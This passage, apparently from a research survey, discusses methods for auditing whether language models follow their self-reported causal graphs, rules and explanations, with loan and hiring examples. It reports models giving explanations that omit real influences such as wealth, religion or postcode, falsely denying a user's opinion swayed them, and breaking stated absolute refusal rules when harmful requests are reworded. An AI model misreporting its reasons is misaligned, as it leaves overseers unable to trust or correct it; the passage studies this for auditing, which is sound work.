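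Whatever the method, the auditor must check that the intended values appear in the text. Human annotators could find or infer 98% of the values in LIBERTy's nurse interviews and all of them in the descriptions of symptoms, but only 85% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues think the model probably filtered out some socially sensitive details, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to change. If an edit were invisible in 15% of texts, a true effect of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.5.

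### Placebo edits and paraphrases

A placebo edit changes the prompt in a way that should not affect the model's decision, such as giving the application a new reference number. It works like a negative control in epidemiology. If changing the reference number shifts the approval rate as much as changing the postcode does, the auditor has no evidence that the postcode itself matters.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had models choose the better of two replies to a question from Reddit. Swapping the order of the replies changed the result in over 30% of cases, so they presented each pair in both orders. Strictly speaking, a loan model that responded to the order of the lines on a form would also violate its graph, which does not include order. But a bank would fix this problem differently from a preference for northerners, so the auditor should report the two separately.

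The placebo should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. For a template, this could mean swapping one short code for another. For a rewrite, the language model that made the real edit should also reword the application without changing any facts. Suppose the loan model approves 60% of the original applications from northerners, 56% after a rewording, and 55% after a rewording that also changes the postcode to a southern one. The rewording accounts for four percentage points of the total five-point drop, and the postcode for only one. When the auditor tests later information by adding a sentence about repayments, the placebo should be an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

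An auditor also needs to test an edit that should have an effect. If raising the debt ratio from 10% to 80% never changes the decision, the model may not be using the details at all. The fact that changing the postcode has no effect would then be little evidence of whether the model follows its graph.

Paraphrasing a question tests whether the result depends on its wording. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same choice in three forms: as a probability above which to act, as how much worse one kind of error was than the other, and as a bet. The forms were equivalent for anyone maximising expected payoff, but weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet, while the strongest models showed little difference. An auditor should use the same question for both versions of an application, then repeat the whole comparison with other wordings. If postcode mattered only when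 the prompt described the loan as a bet, the auditor would have found a violation, but one that might never occur with the prompt the bank uses.

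## Do models ignore the factors they report as irrelevant?

The most direct test so far is the graph-contract audit in *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, which covers admissions and loan-default tasks. The model first reports a graph for the whole task, not for a particular applicant. It then makes predictions about individual cases in fresh prompts without the graph, and the auditors compare these predictions with what the graph implies.

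They change details that the graph implies are irrelevant to see whether the predictions stay the same, and they check whether the model uses information from after the outcome.

Failing the second check may make a model more accurate on past cases, because a debt collector's letter, for example, is strong evidence of a default. But no such letter exists when a bank is deciding whether to lend, so the extra accuracy would be useless.

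The reported graphs often contained commitments clear enough to test, and the models frequently violated them. The audit examined four other explanations for the violations:

- Decoding noise: a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently, so some predictions would change even if the edit had no effect.
- Unstable graphs: if a model reports a different graph each time, its predictions might fit one that it reported on another occasion.
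- Low accuracy: violations might occur only in models that are bad at the task.
- No reminder: a model might follow its graph if the prompt included it.

None of these fully explains the violations, though each may explain some. Most surprisingly, reminders did not solve the problem, even though a model with the graph in its prompt only has to follow an instruction, which is much easier than correctly describing its own behaviour in advance. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* adds that using a larger model does not guarantee a solution either.

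The result for unstable graphs matters to anyone who plans to check a report by asking for it twice, because a model can consistently report the same five arrows and still violate them every time. A violation is more serious when the predictions move further, so a small shift in an applicant's predicted risk matters less than a reversed admission decision.

### What explanations leave out

Other studies measure similar mismatches but start from explanations, weights or rules instead of graphs. Leaving postcode out of an explanation is a weaker claim that it is irrelevant than leaving it out of a graph, because an explanation may give only the main reasons. Matton and colleagues nevertheless treat omitting a factor as an implied claim that it had no influence. This seems fair when the omitted factor matters more than the ones the model names.

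In the earlier nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations for the first pair of candidates cited traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never mentioned gender.

To measure this kind of mismatch, Matton and colleagues give each concept in a question two scores. The first is its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when an edit changes the concept. They calculate it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart. GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old candidate 26% of the time as a man and 70% of the time as a woman, so the effect of gender was

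0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The second score is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, which was zero for gender. For each question, the faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two scores across all the question's concepts.

The main experiments used 50 answers to each version of a question, so an estimated share could easily be seven percentage points off by chance. To reduce this noise, Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all 30 questions in a dataset. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size. If identity usually has a large effect in the other questions, a large estimate for one question stays nearly unchanged. Otherwise, the estimate shrinks. The statistical model makes no assumption about the direction of the effects, because a change of gender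 may help a candidate in one question and hurt them in another. This method can hide exceptions from an auditor. If a loan model used postcode but no other identity factor, the method would underestimate the effect of postcode.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is "generally incompetent". The table gives each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cited it.

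| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

All three models almost always answered that they could not tell. The two GPT models said this was because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when an edit removed the information about wealth, they often chose the man who had asked for help. The actions were still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have made the models more cautious, probably because of safety training. Many people would approve of that caution, but the explanations left out the role that the mention of wealth played in it.

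For GPT-4o, the plain correlation between the two columns is −0.5. A second pooled model moves this towards the average across all questions and gives −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. GPT-3.5 gets a high score of 0.72 because the men's actions, which it always cites, did affect its answer. Yet it almost never cites their wealth, which mattered nearly as much. A good correlation can therefore hide the violation an auditor is looking for, and the individual effects of the omitted factors are more useful for finding it.

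Across the 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty intervals are so wide that this ranking could easily be wrong. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The GPT models rarely cited patients' demographics on the medical questions, and demographics rarely affected their answers, so these omissions were accurate. In one question, about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). Its explanations never mentioned this factor, though they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

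These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their particular biases are a poor guide to those of newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 pairs of job applications to each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of mid-2026, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. An auditor should therefore test for effects in both directions.

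A newer model can still leave an influence out of its explanations, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with religion in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. They report a factor only if its effect is statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, and if the model rarely mentions it even in the pairs where the decision flipped.

### Reported weights and actual weights

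A model can also report how much each factor matters. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested such reports by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences that the researchers knew exactly. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and prefer less natural light. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

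The models learned the preferences well. When they made new choices for the characters, the weights implied by those choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by its choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos does not explain the result.

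A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters using their own assumptions about what those characters would like, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest reported correlation for humans describing their own weights is about 0.80.

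This is good evidence that models can report something about how they decide, and that training improves the reports. It is weaker evidence about factors that a model claims to ignore. The weights were random numbers between −100 and 100, so hardly any attribute was irrelevant, and the experiment could not test whether a model can recognise an irrelevant one. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning to choose in a certain way might also teach a model to describe itself that way.

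*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) included attributes that ought to be irrelevant. It tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all fairly small models, with reasoning turned on and off. Each model chose between two options and named the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The options might be two drugs, for example, rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. One control version replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, and another replaced it with the thickness of the label's border.

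To find out which attribute actually mattered most, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 other problems. The regression estimates a weight for each attribute, and an attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, the contributions are 1.2 and 1.6. Efficacy therefore matters more in this choice, even though safety has the larger weight.

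The models named the packaging or the label in at most 0.3% of cases, and one of these was the main driver in the regressions in at most 1.6%. So the models mostly disregarded the attributes that they treated as unimportant in their answers. However, this is a lenient test, because an attribute can change close decisions without ever making the largest contribution. To test the claim that label thickness has no effect, an auditor would have to check whether its weight is zero.

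Across the three main themes (drugs, public policy and software), the attribute that the model named matched the main driver 61% of the time. This probably understates how accurate the reports were, because the regression predicted only 80% of the models' choices correctly. Where it predicted the wrong option, its main driver was an attribute that favoured that option, and a model is unlikely to give that attribute as its reason for choosing the other. Leaving out those cases would raise the match rate to about three in four. The match rate varied widely, from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy with reasoning.

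### Rules that allow no exceptions

A model that states an absolute rule also implies that some factors are irrelevant. If its stated policy is to refuse every request of a certain kind, then a request's wording and purpose should not affect whether it refuses. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 for their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, including what they do by default, when they make exceptions, and whether a fictional or professional context changes their response. The study then sorted the answers into absolute rules, rules with stated conditions, and rules that also depend on how the request is framed. Answers too vague to test went into a fourth group.

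Mittal then sent the models 450 harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions of them in new conversations, and some harmless requests that looked harmful. The consistency score is the share of responses that matched the model's stated rule, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Consistency score | Original requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
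| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 claimed the most absolute rules and followed their rules least. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reported that it would never help with religious proselytising, but it complied with the requests in that category. For all four models, most violations consisted of complying with requests that the model had reported it would always refuse.

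The last two columns show that wording strongly affected whether the models refused. This contradicts any absolute rule, but the size of the drop may be misleading. A program counted any substantial response as compliance unless it contained one of 48 refusal phrases. It would therefore miscount a refusal in unusual words, or a harmless answer from a model that misunderstood a reworded request. Since there were 20 reworded requests for every original, such errors could lower the scores considerably. Mittal also describes DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorted the rules into types, as external to the models under test, although it was one of the four.

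o4-mini's high score has a different weakness, because it excludes 13 of the 45 categories. In those, the model's description of its policy was too vague to test, often because it declined to give one. A graph with every possible arrow can't be tested this way either, since it reports no factor as irrelevant. An auditor should report how many testable claims a model made about itself, as well as how often its behaviour matched them.

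### Can explanations help others predict a model's behaviour?

Many researchers judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, or how well they help an observer predict what the model would do if the input were different. The observer, a person or another language model, makes predictions with and without the explanation. If a loan model attributes a rejection to the applicant's debt ratio, that explanation should help the observer predict the model's decision on the same application with smaller debts.

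Mayne and colleagues, whose favourable results appeared earlier, measure the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 77% with it, the explanation removes 7 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 23%. The 11% to 37% range given earlier corresponds to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. The models include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

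Their questions mostly ask for yes-or-no predictions from short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each altered question used another real profile that differed in no more than two features. The benefit of explanations averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. No explanation could have reached 100%, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew its most common answer to every question would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for one who read its explanations.

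Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained any self-knowledge by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the benefit fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could provide, such as the fact that cholesterol matters in heart disease, though the remaining tenth was consistent.

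Mayne and colleagues also found that, in predictions of income, explanations were more likely to mislead every observer when the altered profile changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. This is some evidence that the models were not hiding a bias. It does not show that they ignored sex or race, because a small effect on a few decisions would hardly change how often observers were wrong.

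How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explaining themselves were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points but that of a stronger one by only 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. The benefit also depended on how the question was edited. When the altered question included some supporting facts, the stronger observer was right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room to improve. People also predicted better with explanations.

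The least favourable evidence comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a search for behaviour that nobody had planned. An automated system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. One language model picks out unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Few people would think to include the inputs' names in a causal graph of this task.

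Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain such behaviour after the fact. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change it. The explanations did not help any of the observers. Training the two models on the results of past investigations made their explanations useful to weak observers but harmful to strong ones, because the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong.

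The two studies asked different things of an explanation:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short profile with a few named features, or a moral dilemma | Mostly real conversations, often long |
| What the model explains | A choice between two answers | A mistake or other unexpected behaviour |
| Altered input | Another case that differs in one or two features | An edit that an investigator thought might matter |
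| What the observer predicts | The model's new answer | Whether the behaviour becomes much more or less common |

Differences between observers probably don't explain the conflict. Hong and Roth found that strong observers have less to gain from explanations, but in Karvonen and colleagues' study, the untrained models' explanations didn't help weak observers either. Differences between the tasks are a more likely reason, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A model explaining its response to a short profile can hardly avoid mentioning some of the features that matter, while almost any phrase in a long conversation could cause an odd response. Selecting unexpected behaviour also makes the test harder, because behaviour with an obvious cause would seldom seem unexpected. The choice of models may matter as well, because the second study didn't include explanations from any of the leading commercial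 models.

Loan applications are closer to the tasks Mayne and colleagues used, so a bank could expect a model's account of its decisions to be informative on average. That is not enough for an audit, because an explanation that correctly named debt ratio and credit history would help an observer predict most decisions even if the model also used postcode without reporting it.

Reasons that sound natural can hide this sort of influence. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A graph based on the model's reasoning would include an arrow from the show's popularity to the choice, but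 none from its position in the list.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models directly whether a factor was irrelevant. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's opinion to each. In 150 cases for each model, the opinion made the model at least 50 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In another 150, it made little or no difference. The researchers showed the model its verdict and asked whether the verdict would have been different without the opinion.

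Qwen3-8B reported that the opinion had influenced its verdict in nearly every case, including those where it had made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B reported no influence in nearly every case, including the 150 where the opinion had changed its verdict. After training on other examples of its own behaviour, it identified the influence in 11% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations, identified it in 32%.

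## Do a model's reported intermediate steps carry the effect of the input?

A model may report a step that it produces itself, such as the risk rating in Application → Risk rating → Decision. If the model writes the rating down before it decides, an auditor can change the written rating and see whether the decision changes accordingly. The auditor can't edit a rating that exists only inside the model.

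The graph has no direct arrow from Application to Decision, so according to the graph, the rating is a complete mediator. Testing this takes two experiments. If the auditor changes the rating from low risk to high risk and keeps the same application, the decision should change. If the auditor instead keeps the rating and swaps the application for a much worse one, the decision should stay the same.

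| Changing the rating changes the decision | Changing the application, with the rating fixed, changes the decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The rating is a complete mediator |
| Yes | Yes | The application also affects the decision by another route |
| No | Yes | The rating comments on a decision that the model bases on the application |
| No | No | The decision depends on neither, for example because the model approves everybody |

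*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four patterns for models that reason in writing before they answer: a causal chain, full connection, a common cause and isolation.

To run either experiment properly, the auditor needs to insert the rating at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Many commercial services don't allow this, and putting the rating in the prompt instead would make it somebody else's rating.

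### Written reasoning

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran both experiments on ten models in *Correlation or Causation*. To change the reasoning, they replaced parts of it with random content. To change the input, they added a remark suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is w". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long "thinking" text before its explanation, normally got 99.0% of three-digit multiplications right. It got 98.8% right with random thinking, 98.2% with the misleading remark and 65.2% with random steps in the explanation. Only the last drop was statistically significant, so Fu and colleagues classified this case as a causal chain.

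Causal chains appeared in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task for ordinary models, and in 19 of 30 for reasoning models. How a model was trained seemed to matter more than whether it had a thinking text. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, each had causal chains on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs each had them on three of six, no more than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

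Finding a causal chain in this sense doesn't show that the steps completely mediate the input's effect. DeepSeek-R1 still got about two-thirds of the multiplications right with random steps, so it must have used the remaining steps, its thinking text or the question itself. Adding the misleading remark can't show which, because a model could ignore the remark and still calculate directly from the numbers in the question. Changing the numbers would be a better test. If the steps work out 123 × 456 and the question now asks for 123 × 457, a model that relies only on its steps will give the old answer.

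Some arrows may also be missing because the tests were too small to detect the effects. Random steps reduced GPT-4's accuracy on 204 logic problems from 68.6% to 63.7%, which Fu and colleagues counted as no effect. Yet they counted a smaller drop in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on 500 additions, from 99.6% to 97.8%, as an effect of the misleading remark.

Reading the steps is a poor substitute for these experiments. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' reasoning about easy maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" changed when "Hmm, let me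 break this down step by step" was deleted, but not when the earlier sentence giving the length of a sprint was deleted. Many such dependencies may be unimportant, since a different next sentence can still lead to the same answer. But readers who expect the sentence with the relevant fact to be the influential one will often be wrong.

Reported steps can fully mediate an input's effect and still be inaccurate. The blog post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* relays nostalgebraist's argument that the structure question → reasoning → answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. If the loan model marked down every southerner's credit history and then decided from those marks, the marks would carry the whole effect of postcode but misdescribe the applicants. Conversely, a model might list an applicant's debts accurately and then decide by rereading the application.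 Editing the list would have no effect, even though it was a true account of what the model considered.

### Rubrics and checklists

When a model reasons in free-form text, it is often unclear what answer it should give after that text is edited. Rubrics and checklists avoid this problem when a fixed rule turns them into an answer. Researchers have used such rubrics and checklists to test 12 open-weight models on four tasks. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student's answer by marking eight statements true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In one case, the model marked seven statements true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly gave a 6.

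Other edits were less successful. The table shows how often answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small model, matched the checklist or other structure it wrote, and how often they matched both that structure and an edited version of it.

| Task | Matched its own structure | Matched both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a checklist | 63% | 52% |
| Judging claims with a checklist of evidence | 72% | 31% |
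| Checking claims about a table with a formal query | 28% | 19% |
| Predicting a program's output from a step-by-step trace | 55% | 30% |

In the second task, the model failed to follow the edit in 57% of the cases where it had followed its own checklist. A bank that only compared ratings with decisions would have missed these failures.

The model might have failed because it couldn't apply the rule or because it was still using the original text. To find out which, the researchers had models pass the checklist to an external program that applied the rule. The gap between following the original and following the edit almost disappeared, falling below 0.03 in most cases, and they concluded that the main difficulty had been applying the rule. But a model that only copies a checklist into a program has little opportunity to use the original text, so the program would fix either problem. For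 the task with computer programs, the researchers themselves think that capable models ignored the trace and worked out the answer from the code.

The second experiment in the mediator test could distinguish between the two explanations. It keeps the edited checklist but swaps in a different student's answer. If the grade changes, the model is still using the student's answer. If the model gives the same wrong grade every time, it is probably misapplying the rule.

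Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the written structure as the ultimate truth raised its score for matching both versions from 52% to 63% in chemistry, but lowered it from 31% to 21% for judging claims. Training the model on examples that followed edits worked better in chemistry, raising the score to 73%. For judging claims, the same training raised agreement with the model's own checklist from 72% to 93%. But it did not make the model more dependent on the checklist, since the score for matching both versions fell from 31% to 29%.

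A bank could use the external program as a safeguard. The model would rate the debt ratio and credit history, and a fixed rule would turn the ratings into a decision, so the application could affect the decision only through the ratings. The auditor would still have to check whether postcode affected the ratings.

### When the model writes out a causal graph

A model can also write a causal graph as an intermediate step. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, used puzzles that contain a causal claim and a list of which variables are correlated and which are conditionally independent. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the list. The model first writes a summary of all those graphs, in which an edge has a direction only if it points the same way in every graph. In a second step, the model reads the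 puzzle and its summary and judges the claim.

Qwen3.5-27B recognised about 86% of the true claims when it wrote the graph, compared with 72% when it received detailed instructions for the same analysis but answered in one step. In one run, 945 graphs passed a validity check, and the model's answer agreed with its graph in 98.7% of those cases.

This agreement doesn't show that the answer came from the graph, because the model could have derived both from the puzzle. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the graph in 192 puzzles with another valid one that made the opposite answer correct. As a control, they also reordered the entries of the original graph without changing its meaning.

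| What the model saw in the second step | Answer switched to fit the new graph | Answer changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and claim only | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and original puzzle | 28.1% | 3.1% |

The first row shows that the model could read the replacement graph, so difficulty in applying a rule can't explain the drop in the second row. The puzzle also affects the answer directly, so the graph is only a partial mediator when both are present. This is clearer evidence than the checklist experiments provide that models go back to the original text.

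It may be sensible for the model to go back to the puzzle's text, because the replacement graph contradicts it and nobody told the model which to trust. On a separate set of 128 puzzles, the model got 114 right from its own graph alone and 119 when it could also see the puzzle. It had failed to produce a usable graph for six of the 128. Hiding the input forces the model to rely on the step it wrote, but it also prevents the model from recovering if that step is bad.

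These graphs describe the variables in a puzzle, not the model's decision process. A model could depend entirely on such a graph and still be unable to report what drives its loan decisions.

### Recovering the intermediate steps from queries

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues infer a graph from a model's own labels and rewrites, looking for intermediate concepts that the model has not written down. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes it predicts, then labels each text by which classes each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis. The model then rewrites the texts in chains of up to 11 rounds, subject to the acceptance checks described earlier. The inferred graph may contain loops, because a model's concepts might influence each other.

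The researchers require every path from the text to the prediction to run through the concepts. Because the method assumes this complete mediation, the resulting graph can't be evidence for it.

Nobody knows the true graph, so the test is whether each node's parents predict it well. A logistic regression predicts the node from its parents, and its accuracy is compared with the average accuracy for sets of concepts that leave out at least one parent. The table gives both accuracies for the model's final prediction, with the accuracy for the parents first.

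| Task | Gemini-2-Flash | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing one of three diseases | 67% vs 61% | 67% vs 59% | 63% vs 56% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 80% vs 77% | 84% vs 78% | 80% vs 75% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 79% vs 74% | 83% vs 78% | 64% vs 62% |

The parents did better than the average in all nine cases, by two to eight percentage points. When the target was another concept, they did better by one to eleven points. For the final prediction, the parents ranked among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of the trials, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

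This is good evidence that the parents are informative, but it is weaker than a test of conditional independence. The average includes small and uninformative sets, which are easy to beat. More importantly, the comparison leaves out every set that contains all the parents plus other concepts. A test of mediation needs those sets, because other concepts should add no information to a complete set of parents.

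Comparing accuracies could miss a violation even with those sets included. Suppose half of all applicants live in the South, half have a low debt ratio and half have a good credit history, with the three unrelated. The model rejects everyone who doesn't have both a low debt ratio and a good credit history. Among those who have both, it approves all the northerners but only 60% of the southerners.

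We can predict the decision correctly 95% of the time from its reported parents, the applicant's debt ratio and credit history. Any set of variables that lacks either one gives 80% accuracy. Adding postcode leaves accuracy at 95%, because approval is still the best guess for a southerner with a good file. But a conditional independence test would compare approval rates among applicants with good files and find a 40-point gap between North and South.

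The recovered graphs may be more useful for suggesting what to test. On the disease task, the three models produced similar concepts, which matched the symptoms used to generate the texts. On film reviews and Reddit replies, the concepts differed between models, so a list of factors that suits one model may omit factors that influence another.

### Beliefs about two causes of one effect

Belief queries can test a graph even when no decision is involved. Dettki and colleagues used them in an experiment with two independent causes of one effect. In one of their stories, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility.

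If we don't know a society's mobility, learning its interest in religion should not change our estimate of its urbanisation. A Markov violation is a failure of this independence. Dettki and colleagues measure it as |P(C₁ | C₂ present) − P(C₁ | C₂ absent)|, where C₁ and C₂ are the two causes, here urbanisation and interest in religion.

Once we know that a society has high mobility, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely. Suppose high urbanisation and low interest in religion are each present in half of all societies, each produces high mobility 80% of the time, and nothing else produces it. If a society has high mobility and normal interest in religion, its urbanisation must be high. If its interest in religion is low, the probability of high urbanisation is only about 55%. This drop of 45 percentage points is called explaining away, and it equals P(C₁ | effect, C₂ absent) − P(C₁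 | effect, C₂ present), where C₁ is high urbanisation and C₂ is low interest in religion.

The much smaller drop in the students' estimates, about 10 points, may not have been a mistake. If other factors gave every society a 50% chance of high mobility even without the two causes, the correct drop in the same example would be about 12 points. Dettki and colleagues fitted a small causal model to each set of answers, and the students' answers implied a larger role for unmentioned causes. But other causes of mobility can't justify the students' Markov violations, which occurred when they had no information about the society's mobility.

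The earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested four older models on the same questions. GPT-3.5 violated independence even more than the students did. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a probability of about 50% for one cause whether or not the other was present. These three also gave higher probabilities for the effect when more causes were present, so they were using the information in the prompt and not passing the test by answering 50% to everything.

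None of the four models fully succeeded at explaining away. The earlier study tested this in two parts, using the case where nothing is known about the second cause as the baseline. Learning that the second cause is present should make the first less likely, and learning that it is absent should make the first more likely. Gemini clearly lowered its estimate of the first cause when the second was present, but barely raised it when the second was absent. Claude raised its estimate strongly when the second cause was absent, but also raised it when the second was present. The 2026 comparison measures only the difference between the present and absent cases and omits the baseline, so a model with Claude's error could still score well.

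Adding irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many of the newer models, though asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight combinations of story, irrelevant text and prompting style.

Both studies supply the causal graph in the prompt. Neither study has a model report its own graph or tests whether the model's beliefs match that graph.

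An auditor could still test a reported graph the way Dettki and colleagues tested their small causal model. They fitted it to the answers to ten of the eleven questions and checked whether it predicted the answer to the eleventh. The auditor could ask belief queries in fresh conversations that don't mention the graph, fit the graph's probabilities to some of the answers and predict the rest. If a graph with extra arrows predicted those remaining answers much better than the reported one, the AI model's beliefs would probably contain a dependence that its report left out.

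## How many queries does one test need?

A model's answers vary by chance, so the number of queries an auditor needs depends mainly on how small a change they want to detect and where the variation comes from.

### Detecting a shift of five points

Suppose the loan model approves about half of all applications, and the auditor wants to test the claim that postcode has no direct effect on the decision. They draw two random sets of applications, put a northern postcode on one set and a southern postcode on the other, and query the model once per application. Each set is one arm of the experiment.

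With true approval rates p₁ and p₂ and n queries per arm, the observed gap has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

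Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, queries per arm. A shift from 50% to 60% takes only about 385, because doubling the shift cuts the number to roughly a quarter. A shift of a given size takes the most queries when the rates are near 50%. If the model approved 90% of northerners and 85% of southerners, about 680 queries per arm would be enough.

### What pairing saves

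The auditor can save queries by sending the same application in both arms, with only the postcode changed. Some applicants are much stronger than others, and in a paired comparison those differences cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, which also works for one model on two versions of the same application:

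n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

Here n is the number of applicants, δ is the average shift to detect, and K is the number of answers per version. The variance ω² measures how much the effect of postcode differs between applicants, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the model's answers to each version vary between runs.

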